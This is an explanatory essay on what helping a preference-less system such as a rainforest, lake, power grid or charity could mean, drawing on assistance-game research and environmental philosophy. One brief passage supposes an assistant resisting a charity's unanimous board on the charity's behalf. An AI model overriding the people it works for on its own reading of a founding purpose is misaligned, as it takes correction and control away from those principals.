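# What it means to help a system that has no preferences, such as an ecosystem or an institution

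## Why is it hard to say what helping a rainforest means?

On the usual account, helping someone means serving what that person wants. Researchers who work on helpful artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly adopted this account and made it precise by having the machine find out a person's goals and then act on them. But people also try to help systems that want nothing, or don't want things in the way a person does. Conservationists restore lakes, trustees look after charities, and engineers keep power networks running. People talk as if such a system could be in better or worse condition, and a human or machine helper might become very good at improving it, but the helper cannot ask the system what it wants. Ecologists, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have each had to consider whether "helping" means anything definite here, and what would make one state of the system better for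 it than another.

Almost everyone would agree that clearing a large part of a rainforest damages it and that stopping the clearing protects it. It is much harder to say what the damage is, since the forest has no preference for keeping its trees. The plants and animals living there have no common aim, and they spend much of their energy competing with one another. A strangler fig grows at the expense of the tree that holds it up. When an old tree falls, the gap lets in light for the seedlings but dries out the ferns. A helper therefore can't decide what to do by asking what the forest wants, even though "do not clear the forest" seems a perfectly good instruction.

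A principal is the person or thing on whose behalf a helper acts. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, quote the American legal definition, in which the principal "manifests assent" to the arrangement and the helper acts "subject to the principal's control". The helper also owes loyalty, so everything they do within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. Where the instructions don't cover something, the helper may do what they reasonably understand the task to need. For example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier. A rainforest can perhaps benefit from a helper's work, but it cannot appoint the helper or step in when the helper gets things wrong. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly observes that a river with legal personhood "certainly is not asking for these things of its own accord". A steward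 is a human or AI who acts on behalf of a system that can neither instruct nor correct them.

In the sense that matters for a forest, an agent is anything that one can usefully describe as having aims and choosing actions that serve them. Philosophers and AI researchers more often use the word this way, while lawyers use it for the helper. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that belongs to the one who holds it and can guide its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", which includes a holder. A forest ranger may prefer standing trees to pasture, but that preference belongs to the ranger, not the forest.

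### The assistance game

The clearest mathematical version of help as serving someone's goals is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it for two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. A parameter θ (theta), drawn at random at the start, encodes the human's goal. Both players know how likely each value of θ was, but only the human sees the value drawn. At every step, both players act, observe each other's action, and receive the same payoff, which depends on θ. The robot therefore succeeds exactly as much as the human does, but it does not know at the start what counts as success. It has to infer this from the human's actions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

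In their worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. It initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, two paperclips whenever it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. A robot that sees two staples can conclude that θ is below one third, with an average of one sixth. Ninety staples then have an expected worth of 75 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes staples. If the robot hadn't seen her choice, its best option would have been the mixed batch, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. Averaged over all values of θ,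 watching her first raises the worth of the robot's output from 50 to about 67.

She also has a reason to teach the robot. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she were working alone. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each. She loses 0.02 units by doing this, but the robot then makes a mixed batch worth 50 to her instead of 90 staples worth 45.9.

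In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the model well beyond toy cases, to an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of blocks the human placed or broke from about 200 to 158, and the two finished more of the house. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, is a theoretical study of a repeated version of the game, in which the human again knows the goal and the assistant observes only her actions.

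All of this depends on the human having a goal before the robot arrives. That goal, θ, is a fact about her, which the robot can get right or wrong. It also has to affect what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how closely the robot assumes her behaviour follows her preferences, and a robot that treats the two as independent learns nothing from watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task in which the human's first block is the right move for either of two target shapes, so the robot's belief about her goal does not change.

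Those are failures to read a goal that exists. With a rainforest the trouble comes earlier, because nobody has shown that there is a θ to read. The shared payoff, which is what makes the robot a helper in the first place, then has nothing to refer to. (A machine that ran the procedure on a lake anyway would still arrive at some belief or other, but a belief about what?)

Counting the inhabitants as the principals instead would not clearly settle what helping the forest means. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that acts for many humans with different payoffs, and in the case it analyses most closely, the robot maximises the sum of those payoffs. Applying this to a forest would require a payoff for every fig and beetle. Even then, the sum would measure how the inhabitants are doing, which is not obviously how the forest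 is doing. A well-run zoo with a botanical garden might give each inhabitant an easier life, but the forest would no longer exist.

The difficulty remains even for people who reject the preference account of helping humans. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls that account "preferentist" and argues against it because preferences change over time, some options are hard to compare, and people's preferences derive from their values. It proposes that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. This approach depends much less on preferences, but a good assistant still understands and respects the values of the person it helps. A rainforest has no values of its own, so the standards for its steward would have to be based on something else.

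### The exchange between Flint and Shah

Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, brought the rainforest into this debate after attending a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley laboratory of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper. CHAI's *Our Research* gives its aim as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". In *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, Flint credited the laboratory with dropping the old assumption that a machine receives its complete objective at the start. But he noted that it still assumed the human and the machine are both well described as having objectives. He asked whether a machine could observe a rainforest and deduce what it would mean to assist it. He thought the same problem applied to people, since a human being looks like a unified agent only at a certain level of detail.

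Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher from the same laboratory, disagreed in a comment under the post, arguing that "help X" means something only when one views X as pursuing some goal. Helping a rainforest made sense to him only insofar as he could model the forest as an agent, figure out what it was "trying to do" and help it do that. One could also read the phrase as an instruction to do what environmentalists want, but then the helper is serving environmentalists, and the instruction is about human desires rather than an objective fact about the forest. Shah granted that a reward function, the kind of formula in the office-supplies example, might fit a forest badly, but he did not think this ruled out seeing the forest as an agent.

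His position is forceful because he asks where a standard of good for the forest would come from. Such a standard is a rule by which one state counts as better for the system than another. Without one, we can say that a cleared forest differs from a standing one, but not that the difference is a loss. If the standard comes from the way the forest itself works, then the forest in effect has a goal. If it comes from outside, we ought to say whose it is. Anyone who believes there is another possibility needs to explain it.

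Flint replied that it seems possible to help a country, through economic advice or military assistance, without simply helping each of its inhabitants, even though a country is pretty far from being an agent. It seems even easier to help a tree by bringing it water and nutrients, cleaning parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches, yet he questioned whether an individual tree really has goals. He conceded that one way to help a living thing is to interpret it as an agent and serve the goals attributed to it, but he denied that this was the only way. Doing without agent concepts altogether seemed to him more plausible than working hard to fit an agent model to things it describes poorly, although he admitted that he did not know how to do without them.

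His case is stronger than that admission suggests. Gardeners looked after trees long before anyone had a theory of agency, and people arguably say that a tree is "trying" to take up water because they already know that water is good for it. If so, the goal they attribute to the tree expresses a judgment they have already made and cannot be what makes that judgment right. Attributing the wrong goal can also do harm. A steward who insisted on finding one goal for a forest full of competing organisms would have to choose one, perhaps the total mass of wood, and might turn the forest into a plantation.

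Shah replied that the tree takes in water and nutrients and produces fruit and seeds, in a way that would not happen at random, and that helping it means making it succeed more at this. He suggested that money and power would probably serve the country's goal, whatever that goal was. He also said that he would now replace his references to pursuing a goal with Flint's notion of an "optimizing system", which covers more than agents. This brought the two much closer to agreement.

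Shah and Flint hardly disagree about the tree in practice, since both would water it. Their disagreement would matter for the rainforest, but neither got far with it. Shah never said what the forest was trying to do, and a forest, unlike a tree, produces no seeds of its own. Flint's examples are mostly ones where everybody already agrees on what help would be, so they give no rule for cases where people differ. Another commenter, Raemon, found the idea of helping a rainforest a bit nonsensical at first glance, but worried that helping a human might turn out to be nearly as nonsensical. Shah, less worried, thought that interpretation takes some work and things get fuzzy in extreme situations, but that it should not be too hard to add some value without causing massive harm. That is probably right for a tree, but less clearly right for a system that can settle into either of two conditions,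 each of which suits somebody.

### A lake, a power network and a charity

A shallow lake can stay either clear or turbid for years. When the water is clear, light reaches the bottom, where plants take root and help keep the mud in place. When it is turbid, algae and stirred-up mud block the light, and the plants struggle to return. Swimmers and many water birds do better with clear water, while bream and carp do very well in turbid water. Some of the lake's animals may have something at stake, and its human neighbours certainly have preferences, but the lake itself has no preference between the two conditions and no way to choose one.

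An electricity network looks more as if it has preferences. It has to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, and operators judge that balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which in most of the world they hold close to 50 cycles per second. If the frequency drifts, automatic equipment brings it back. But engineers chose that number and could have chosen another. Eastern Japan runs at 50, for example, and western Japan at 60. The equipment carries out the preferences of the people who design, run and pay for the network.

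People disagree about whether a charity with a written purpose, such as relieving poverty in one town, has preferences. Its trustees deliberate, vote and act in its name, and in many countries it can own property and sign contracts. The philosopher Christian List holds that agency can arise in social "hardware" as well as in biological and electronic kinds, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) follows him in allowing for non-human agents, including legal entities. If that is right, a charity that chooses consistently among its options may well have preferences of its own. A sceptic will answer that individual trustees made all of those choices and that the purpose came from a founder.

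Even if we agree with List, it is still unclear what a helper should do. Suppose the trustees vote, unanimously and sincerely, to spend the money on an opera house. An assistant that helps build it is helping the charity if the charity's preferences are whatever its board decides. But if the founding document sets those preferences, the assistant ought to resist the board on the charity's behalf.

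## Can anything be good for a thing that wants nothing?

Unlike a charity, a lake has no founding document for its helpers to argue over, yet people readily talk about what would be good for it. Suppose a residents' association makes a murky lake clear and says the work was good for the lake. This could mean that the lake itself is better off, that the people and animals who depend on it are better off, or that the world is better for having a clear lake in it, whoever gains or loses. It could also mean that the lake now works better in some respect, such as holding back the nutrients that wash in from nearby farms.

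In ordinary conversation nobody needs to separate these claims, because they are often true together. But some can be true when others are false. A water company that removed every living thing from its reservoir might make it work better as a water supply and benefit its customers, but few people would say that the company had helped the lake.

In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes the useful from the beneficial. A thing is useful if it favours an end that someone is pursuing, and beneficial if it promotes the good, or welfare, of some being. Even a person can benefit from something that works against his ends. We sometimes say that it was good for a man that one of his plans failed, meaning that whatever harmed the plan did him good.

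For von Wright, judging that something is beneficial therefore involves judging both what it causes and whether those effects belong to the good of the being in question. An ecologist can address the causal question for a lake by measuring light and algae before and after the work, but more measurements of that sort will not show that the clearer water belongs to the lake's own good.

Von Wright thinks a being has a good of its own only if it can be well or ill, or can thrive, which is roughly the same as having a life. Plants and animals literally have a life, while cars have one only metaphorically. He grants that it is natural to say that oil is good for a car or that violent shocks harm a watch. But a good car is one that serves human purposes well, so if the oil serves anybody's good, it is the owner's. He leaves open whether families, nations and states have a good of their own. He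 accepts talk of their life and welfare, but their welfare may be only the welfare of their members. A lake is hard to place in this scheme because it is full of living things but may not itself have a life.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses a different pair of terms, functional good and final good. *The Human Good* counts something as functionally good for a thing if it tends to maintain or promote that thing's ability to serve its function, as oil does for a car. Nobody made organisms to serve a function, but Korsgaard takes from Aristotle the idea that an organism's function is to maintain its own form. It does this through nutrition because it is constantly wearing out, so water is good for a tree in much the same way as oil is good for a car. A final good is something worth seeking for its own sake. In her view, animals have one because they experience some things as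 attractive and others as threatening, and act accordingly. Oil helps a car run, but it isn't good for the car's own sake, because it makes no difference to the car whether it runs or rusts.

Korsgaard also thinks that functional goods are relative to someone. A hammer has to be heavy enough to drive a nail but light enough for its user to swing, and it would be useless to a fish. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she argues more generally that everything good is good for someone, meaning, at least primarily, a human being or an animal. On her account, to call a thing simply good is to say that we have decided it is worth promoting. If lakes are like hammers in this respect, a lake that filters water well is good for whoever needs the water.

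### What well-defined help would require

In this debate, something has an interest if things can go better or worse for it, even if it takes no interest in anything. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi reports three conditions for an account of a plant's interests from a 2019 book by John Basl, a philosopher who works on the moral status of plants and machines. First, the account must not be arbitrary, so something about the organism must determine what is good for it. Second, what is good for the organism must not reduce to the interests of people or other organisms. Third, it must be good for the organism itself.

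This last condition comes from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who calls it subject-relativity. For Sumner, welfare is how well a life is going for the one whose life it is, which is different from how admirable the life is. A tenor might perfect his voice and still be miserable. Moosavi shows how easy this condition is to miss. The purpose of her eyes is to see, but she benefits when they do, and her eyes do not. The purpose of her exercise routine is to make her fitter, but the routine gains nothing when it succeeds. Identifying a thing's purpose therefore does not establish who benefits when that purpose is met.

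Basl asks whether an organism has interests at all. Someone who wants to act on those interests also needs a boundary and a time span, which are not on his list. A helper needs the boundary to know which plants, water and soil count as part of the thing. The time span matters because the same act can improve a thing this year and damage it over twenty years.

Watering a tree in a dry summer does fairly well against all five. The tree's roots take up water and its leaves wilt without it, whoever is looking, so the judgment is not arbitrary, at least if the way a tree is organised can set a standard for it. The benefit also doesn't seem to reduce to anyone else's. Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) gives the example of a field of corn, for which a drought would be bad even if the farmer had abandoned it. He also points out that weed killer is useful to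 people because it is bad for weeds, which would be odd to say if "bad for weeds" only meant "bad for us". (He does not think this settles the matter, since ordinary talk may be confused.) A gardener knows roughly where the tree ends, and the tree's own life provides a rough time span. Frequent shallow watering may perk up a sapling this week but leave it with poor roots next year, and most gardeners would judge by the roots. As for subject-relativity, if anything benefits from the water in its own right, it is the tree, but people dispute whether a tree can benefit in its own right.

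The case that clearing the lake helps the lake is much weaker. Two ecologists can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether clear water is better for the lake, because the turbid condition also sustains itself and supports plenty of life. If one sets aside the swimmers, anglers, ducks and bream, the two conditions still differ, but it is hard to say what would make the change an improvement or what would benefit from it. Plants on the bottom gain light and bream lose their feeding grounds, but these are gains and losses for the lake's inhabitants rather than for the lake itself.

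The boundary matters more than it did for the tree. Flushing nutrients downstream helps the lake if the stream that leaves it lies outside the boundary, but only moves the problem if the stream lies inside. The time span matters too. Taking out most of the bream might clear the water for a few summers, but over thousands of years many shallow lakes fill with silt and turn into marsh. Continued dredging would preserve the lake, while leaving it alone would allow a change that is normal for such lakes, and we can't decide between them just by aiming to help the lake. People could at least agree on a boundary and a time span, and the residents' association could write both into its contract with the engineers, but naming the lake as a beneficiary in that contract wouldn't make it one.

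### Does a beneficiary need a point of view?

Sentientists hold that only beings capable of feeling have interests. On their view, nothing can be good for the lake because nobody is there to benefit. The argument usually comes up in debates about legal rights for nature. Williams (2025) sets it out in steps in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, although he rejects the conclusion. Something can have rights only if it has interests strong enough to put others under a duty. Such interests require welfare, and welfare requires sentience. Rivers and forests are not sentient, so they have no welfare, no interests of this kind and no rights. The claim that matters for the question of help is that welfare requires sentience. Williams quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who says that interests in a "strict, nonmetaphorical sense" require a capacity for suffering or pleasure.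 Joel Feinberg, another defender of the view, explained claims about what is good for a plant as claims about what is good for sentient beings. Basl illustrates this with a maple tree. On Feinberg's account, pouring acid on it would be bad because people want maples to flourish.

Psychological harm requires caring about one's condition as well as having experiences. Basl, who does not think that all interests are psychological, describes an artificial mind that can see colours but has no response to them. Showing it a red square and then leaving it in the dark would do it no harm. He thinks the same would be true of a mind that had the sensations we call painful but was unable to care about them. A lake cannot be harmed in this way either, because it has no experiences at all.

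If the sentientists are right, "help the lake" is shorthand for helping the people and animals who live in or around it. Shah's suggestion that helping a rainforest might mean doing what environmentalists want was a version of this, but sentientists also count the animals, and they consider welfare as well as wants. This reading identifies real beneficiaries whose condition we can study. But it still doesn't give us a single instruction, because what suits the ducks doesn't suit the bream. In a footnote, Korsgaard describes orphaned cheetahs that learn to hunt because their keeper ties up a goat for them to catch. She thinks such cases cast doubt on whether all animals could ever have what is good for them at the same time, and she also argues that it makes no sense to add up the goods of different creatures.

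Sentientists who accept such sums get an answer in principle, but it may not be the one the residents' association had in mind. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, by the organisation Animal Ethics, points out that ecosystems change all the time and that much restoration work kills animals, for instance when managers shoot deer to protect a plant from grazing. It argues that if people are going to intervene in nature anyway, they should do so for the sentient beings who live there. A steward who followed this advice might remove the pike and feed the roach. The animals might be better off, but probably no one would call that helping the lake.

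Kenneth Goodpaster, who in the 1970s argued that plants deserve moral consideration, replied that sentientists mistake a signal of welfare for welfare itself. Animals evolved the capacity for pleasure and pain because it helped them find what they needed and avoid what threatened them. The pain of a burn signals damage and makes the animal pull away, but the damage was already bad. Goodpaster quoted a comparison of pleasure to applause, which is a sign that a job was done well and not the job itself. An amoeba also moves towards some things and away from others, but it does so chemically, without feeling anything. If welfare lies in success and not in the signal of it, then something that feels nothing can still have welfare, provided there is something for it to succeed at.

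Something can be bad for a person even if he doesn't feel it. A person who cannot feel pain may walk on a broken ankle, and the break is bad for him before he notices it. Basl describes two men whose lives feel exactly alike, except that one man's wife is secretly unfaithful and he never finds out. His life seems worse. But the injured man and the deceived husband both have a point of view, and Basl doubts that an authentic life could benefit a being with no attitudes at all. These cases suggest that welfare includes more than feelings, but not that there can be welfare where nobody ever feels anything.

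The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argued that ecosystems, like people, have an interest in the integrated functioning of their life processes. Animal Ethics disagrees, and asks us to imagine falling into an irreversible coma while those processes carry on unchanged. It claims that we would then have no interest in continuing, so the functioning had mattered only because it made good experiences possible. This intuition is common, though not universal, and Goodpaster's account of evolution does not answer it. Explaining why animals evolved to feel pain does not show that what the pain evolved to protect is what matters for the animal now. Natural selection favoured having many offspring, for example, but few people think that every child they decide not to have is a loss to them.

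Even if Goodpaster is right about trees and amoebas, his argument does little to show that anything can be good for the lake. An amoeba moves away from acid, but it is much less clear that a lake seeks or avoids anything, or that it has functions of its own as a tree seems to.

### McShane's five responses

The environmental philosopher Katie McShane thinks that conservationists now have to say directly what it means for an ecosystem to do well. They used to restore a place to its earlier condition and assume that the restored ecosystem would do well, but in a changing climate, what grew there before may not survive. McShane argues that the usual case for giving interests to single organisms and denying them to ecosystems is weak, partly because organisms are less separate than they look. For example, thousands of species of bacteria live in a human body and help to regulate its metabolism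 and immune system. She does not conclude that ecosystems have interests, but describes five possible responses, each with drawbacks.

The most cautious option is to broaden the idea of an individual to include some ecosystems. One might even say that the world contains systems nested inside other systems, and that we can choose which to treat as individuals for moral purposes. This deals with the blurred line between organisms and ecosystems, but it does not establish what a newly included individual's interests are. People who count a lake as an individual can still attribute their own wishes to it.

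Conservation biologists have mostly looked for some fact about ecosystems that could serve as their good, such as health, integrity or biodiversity. Such facts appeal to stewards because they can be studied. But somebody has to show why the chosen fact is good for the ecosystem, when it might only be good for us or be what we imagine we would want in its place. A lake association that measures success by the number of plant species still has to explain why the lake is better off with forty species than with twenty.

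Another possibility is to drop the requirement that a thing with interests have anything like its own point of view. Some theories of human welfare already do this in part, by counting certain things as good for people because of the kind of creature people are, whatever any one person thinks. McShane's worry is political, because respect for each person's point of view protects people from rulers who claim to know their subjects' true interests and find that these coincide with the interests of the state. Anyone who drops the requirement needs other evidence that the interests they attribute to a thing really belong to it. Unlike a person, a lake cannot complain when its steward is confidently wrong about its interests.

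One could also accept, as sentientists do, that only subjects of experience have interests. McShane mentions a practical drawback, that environmental policy would have to be based only on what is good for conscious individuals, and a philosophical one, that a planet covered in forest but without conscious life would have no value. Some people find the second consequence quite easy to accept.

The remaining response leaves the lake's interests aside and drops the assumption that all good must be good *for* something. Damage to an ecosystem could then be bad without being bad for the ecosystem. This fits how many people feel about a felled forest, and it can be combined with the sentientist view of interests. But its defenders have to explain what counts as damage, why something like biodiversity would be good if it benefited no one, and how to weigh this kind of good against the welfare of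 people and animals.

Korsgaard would reject this idea, since she holds that nothing is good without being good for someone. Yet the abstract of her earlier article *On Having a Good* (2014) acknowledges a difficulty that gives the idea some support. A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if the two worlds contain entirely different individuals, so nobody is better off in the happy one than they would have been in the other. If that judgment is sound, perhaps a state of the world can be better without being better for anyone. But both worlds are full of creatures who feel, so extending the idea to lakes would take much more argument. Even then, a steward who relied on it would be protecting something valuable, as a museum protects a painting, and not strictly helping the lake.

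### Being able to benefit and having a claim

Jonathan Newman, a Canadian biologist, compares ecosystems with works of art for a similar reason. His recent preprint, *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, responds to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists asked their colleagues to consider the "intrinsic value of natural ecosystems". Newman thinks this could be a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim is that people value ecosystems for their own sake, as they value paintings. That is plainly true, but someone who destroys a painting wrongs the people who cared about it, not the painting. The strong claim is that ecosystems have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes and that binds people whether or not they value ecosystems. Newman thinks ecologists often rely on the strong claim without having argued for it.

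Someone could argue that ecosystems have value for the same reasons people and animals do, such as sentience, autonomy, interests or a unified welfare. Newman replies that ecosystems have none of these. Calling an ecosystem healthy or degraded describes how it operates, for instance how stable it is, and does not imply that anything has benefited. Someone might answer that an ecosystem's integrity is its welfare. Newman responds that integrity either redescribes how well the system performs or is meant as a real good of its own. Anyone who means the second has to explain how a system without a unified subject could have such a good.

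The other way is to treat integrity as a separate source of value, alongside welfare. Newman imagines a rainforest reserve whose managers, for the forest's own sake, forbid hunting and clearing by an Indigenous community that has depended on the forest for generations. If both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, the managers still need a way to decide which should take priority.

Newman's dilemma about integrity is hard to escape, and it applies to anyone who thinks that measuring an ecosystem's health is enough to establish what is good for it. His point about conflict proves less, because two patients who need the same kidney also have conflicting claims, and nobody infers that one of them has no value. Newman presents the point only as a demand for a rule for weighing the values, not as a refutation. So he has shown that defenders of the strong claim have work left to do,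 but he hasn't shown that ecosystems could not have such value.

Newman writes mainly about what people owe to ecosystems, which is a separate question from whether an ecosystem can benefit from anything. Moosavi notes that having interests is at most a necessary condition for counting morally. Basl goes further and accepts that trees and even knives have interests, but denies that these interests matter morally. It is normal to separate these questions. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to make his living as an assassin, as Korsgaard remarks, but we have no duty to help him acquire them. Most gardeners would agree that pulling up a dandelion is bad for the dandelion, and they feel no guilt about doing it.

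A right also need not rest on its holder's benefit alone. A journalist has a right to protect her sources, but as Williams points out, her professional interest would not be enough to justify it if the public did not gain from a free press. Corporations, universities and states also have rights, although they feel nothing. Williams argues that a critic who accepts these rights cannot dismiss the rights of rivers just because rivers are not sentient. If he is correct, the residents' association could owe the lake a duty, and could wrong the lake by breaking it, even if nothing is good or bad for the lake itself. The association would then have a reason to take care in how it treats the lake, but it would still need another basis for deciding whether to make the water clear.

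## Can a system's functions tell us what helps it?

We might judge what helps a lake by what its parts are for. People already reason this way about trees. A tree's roots are for taking in water and nutrients, so watering it in a drought helps it and damaging the roots harms it, and we can say this without supposing that the tree wants anything. Moosavi calls this the Function Argument. Whatever lets an organism's parts serve their purposes is good for the organism, and whatever interferes with them is bad for it.

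Ecologists often speak of the functions of whole species in a forest or lake, as well as those of roots and leaves. In a clear shallow lake, the plants on the bottom help keep the water clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and sheltering the water fleas that eat algae. If keeping the water clear is the plants' function, replanting a murky lake restores a part that had stopped working, much as a surgeon repairs a heart valve. But if clear water is only a side effect of the plants' growth, replanting changes the lake without obviously repairing it.

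Only some of a thing's effects are its functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno say in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009) that people who call pumping the heart's function seem to be claiming both that pumping helps explain why hearts exist and that it sets a standard a particular heart can fail to meet. A helper mainly needs the standard, because without one there is no difference between repairing a thing and merely altering it. Philosophers have developed three main theories of what makes an effect a function, and these theories give different answers about the water plants.

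### What natural selection favoured

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. But the definition also fits things that have no function. In an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, which Moosavi repeats, a stick floating down a river catches on a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would say that the stick is there in order to make it.

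Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoided such cases with the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, while the thumping sound made no difference, so the heart's function is to pump. A diseased heart still has this function, because the function depends on what hearts did in the animal's ancestors, so the theory can explain how a heart malfunctions.

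Basl similarly defines something as good for an organism without feelings if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. The organism's ends are exactly what selection acting on individual organisms favoured in its ancestors.

On this theory, the leaves of a water plant are for catching light, and its roots are partly for holding it in place. Settled mud may be only a side effect of the roots' grip, as the thump is of the heartbeat. Selection might have favoured plants that cleared the water, because clear water lets more light reach them, but the extra light also reaches neighbouring plants that did nothing to clear it, which would weaken the advantage. Even if clearing the water is one of the plants' ends, Basl's definition makes it good for the plants and leaves open whether it is good for the lake.

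### Goals and by-products

After a storm stirs up the mud, a clear lake with healthy plant beds soon becomes clear again, much as a cut heals. The environmental philosopher Harley Cahen argued that this resemblance misleadingly suggests that the lake has a goal of its own. He thought that goals could plausibly give rise to interests, but that we have to distinguish a system's real goals from the incidental effects of what its parts do. In the lake, plants grow towards the light, water fleas eat algae and pike hunt roach. All this activity keeps the water clear, although none of it need have evolved for that purpose.

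Similarly, a footpath across a field stays free of grass because many people use it to get somewhere else. If it becomes overgrown during a wet month, it soon reappears when the walkers return, though none of them is trying to maintain it.

Cahen found it hard to see how a whole ecosystem could have a genuine goal unless natural selection had worked on whole communities, favouring those whose members kept them stable. Mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory explain what happens in ecosystems mostly through individual organisms. If this explanation is right, an ecosystem's stability is a by-product and cannot give it interests.

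People who attribute interests to trees but not to lakes often argue that interests depend on biological goals, goals on functions, and functions on natural selection. On this view, only a "unit of selection" can have interests, and ecosystems don't qualify because they don't reproduce. McShane replies that philosophers of biology now use several concepts in place of this one. Replicators make copies of themselves, and most philosophers think that only genes do this. Interactors deal directly with the environment and do well or badly in it. They include organisms, probably groups, and, some people would add, ecosystems. A third concept covers whatever comes to show adaptations over many generations, and the main candidates are species and genes. Trees would have no interests if interests belonged to replicators, and lakes might have some if interests belonged to interactors. McShane cannot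 find a reading of "unit of selection" on which individual organisms have interests and larger wholes do not.

She also borrows an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The lake behind a beaver dam helps the beaver's genes spread, so one can count the lake as a trait that selection has shaped, even though it lies outside the beaver's body.

McShane's reply works against anyone who relies on the phrase "unit of selection", but Cahen's distinction can be made without it. Natural selection shaped leaves partly through what they contributed to the survival and reproduction of their trees, but no one has shown that it shaped waterweed through what waterweed contributed to the survival of lakes. The beaver's lake is no exception, since it exists for the benefit of the beaver or its genes. Someone who thinks a lake has a goal still has to show that selection acted on whole lake communities,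 or find another source of goals.

### Objections to relying on the past

McShane also doubts that past selection is a good guide to what benefits even a single organism. On the selected-effects theory, what is good for a plant now is whatever gave its ancestors an advantage. This works fairly well while the plant's surroundings resemble theirs, but as the climate changes, more organisms will have harmful traits that once gave their ancestors an advantage. For example, snowshoe hares turn white in winter, and where the snow comes late they stand out against brown ground. It would be odd to say that turning white is still good for those hares.

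A defender could answer that selection favoured the white coat because it hid the hares, so the coat's purpose is to hide them and it now fails to do so. That seems right about hares. But if we keep asking what each trait was for, we end up at survival and reproduction, and the functions of particular parts then give a helper little guidance. The helper would have to work out what keeps hares alive in the new climate, and may not be able to learn this from their evolutionary history.

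Basl and the philosopher Ronald Sandler raised a different difficulty, which they call the symmetry puzzle. Suppose a laboratory builds a waterweed identical in every cell to a wild one, and both plants wilt in heat and recover in shade. If only natural selection can give an organism ends, then shade is good for the wild plant but neither good nor bad for the engineered one. This is very hard to believe, since the plants themselves are identical. The puzzle counts against the view of the philosopher Gary Varner, who based biological interests on natural selection in order to exclude machines. Basl concludes that it doesn't matter whether a thing's ends came from evolution or from a designer, and he accepts that machines, like the engineered plant, therefore have interests.

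Moosavi's more basic objection is that a part's past effects can explain why it exists today without showing that those effects are good for anyone. Bedau argued that even clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, because they replicate and some forms spread at the expense of others. Few people would infer that anything is good for a clay crystal. We can infer a benefit from a history of selection only if we already assume that the thing's survival is good.

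### What the analyst wants to explain

On the causal-role theory that the philosopher Robert Cummins published in 1975, a part's function is relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. If the best explanation includes what the part can do, then doing that is its function. The heart's function is pumping if we are explaining how the body circulates nutrients. The function doesn't depend on why the part exists or whether it evolved, so the theory applies to engineered plants and to systems that never reproduce.

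Water plants have functions on this theory, because an ecologist explaining how the lake stays clear will mention that the plants hold down the mud. But algae and bream have functions in the same sense, because an ecologist explaining how a murky lake stays murky will mention that algae shade the bottom and bream stir up the mud as they feed. Morrow, in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, is even willing to speak of a lake's capacity to kill its fish. In nutrient-rich water, algae can form mats that block the light, and after a bloom the organisms that decompose dead algae can use up the oxygen. An analyst explaining the dead fish would have to count using up the oxygen as a function.

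Philosophers call this the liberality problem, because the theory counts too many activities as functions. Morrow observes that ecologists are more selective. They count decomposition as a function but not the removal of oxygen from a lake, browsing by deer but not overbrowsing, and sea otters eating sea urchins but not eliminating them. She doesn't think ecologists exclude these activities because they disapprove of them, since they count promoting fire as a function of eucalyptus trees even when the fires are severe and destructive.

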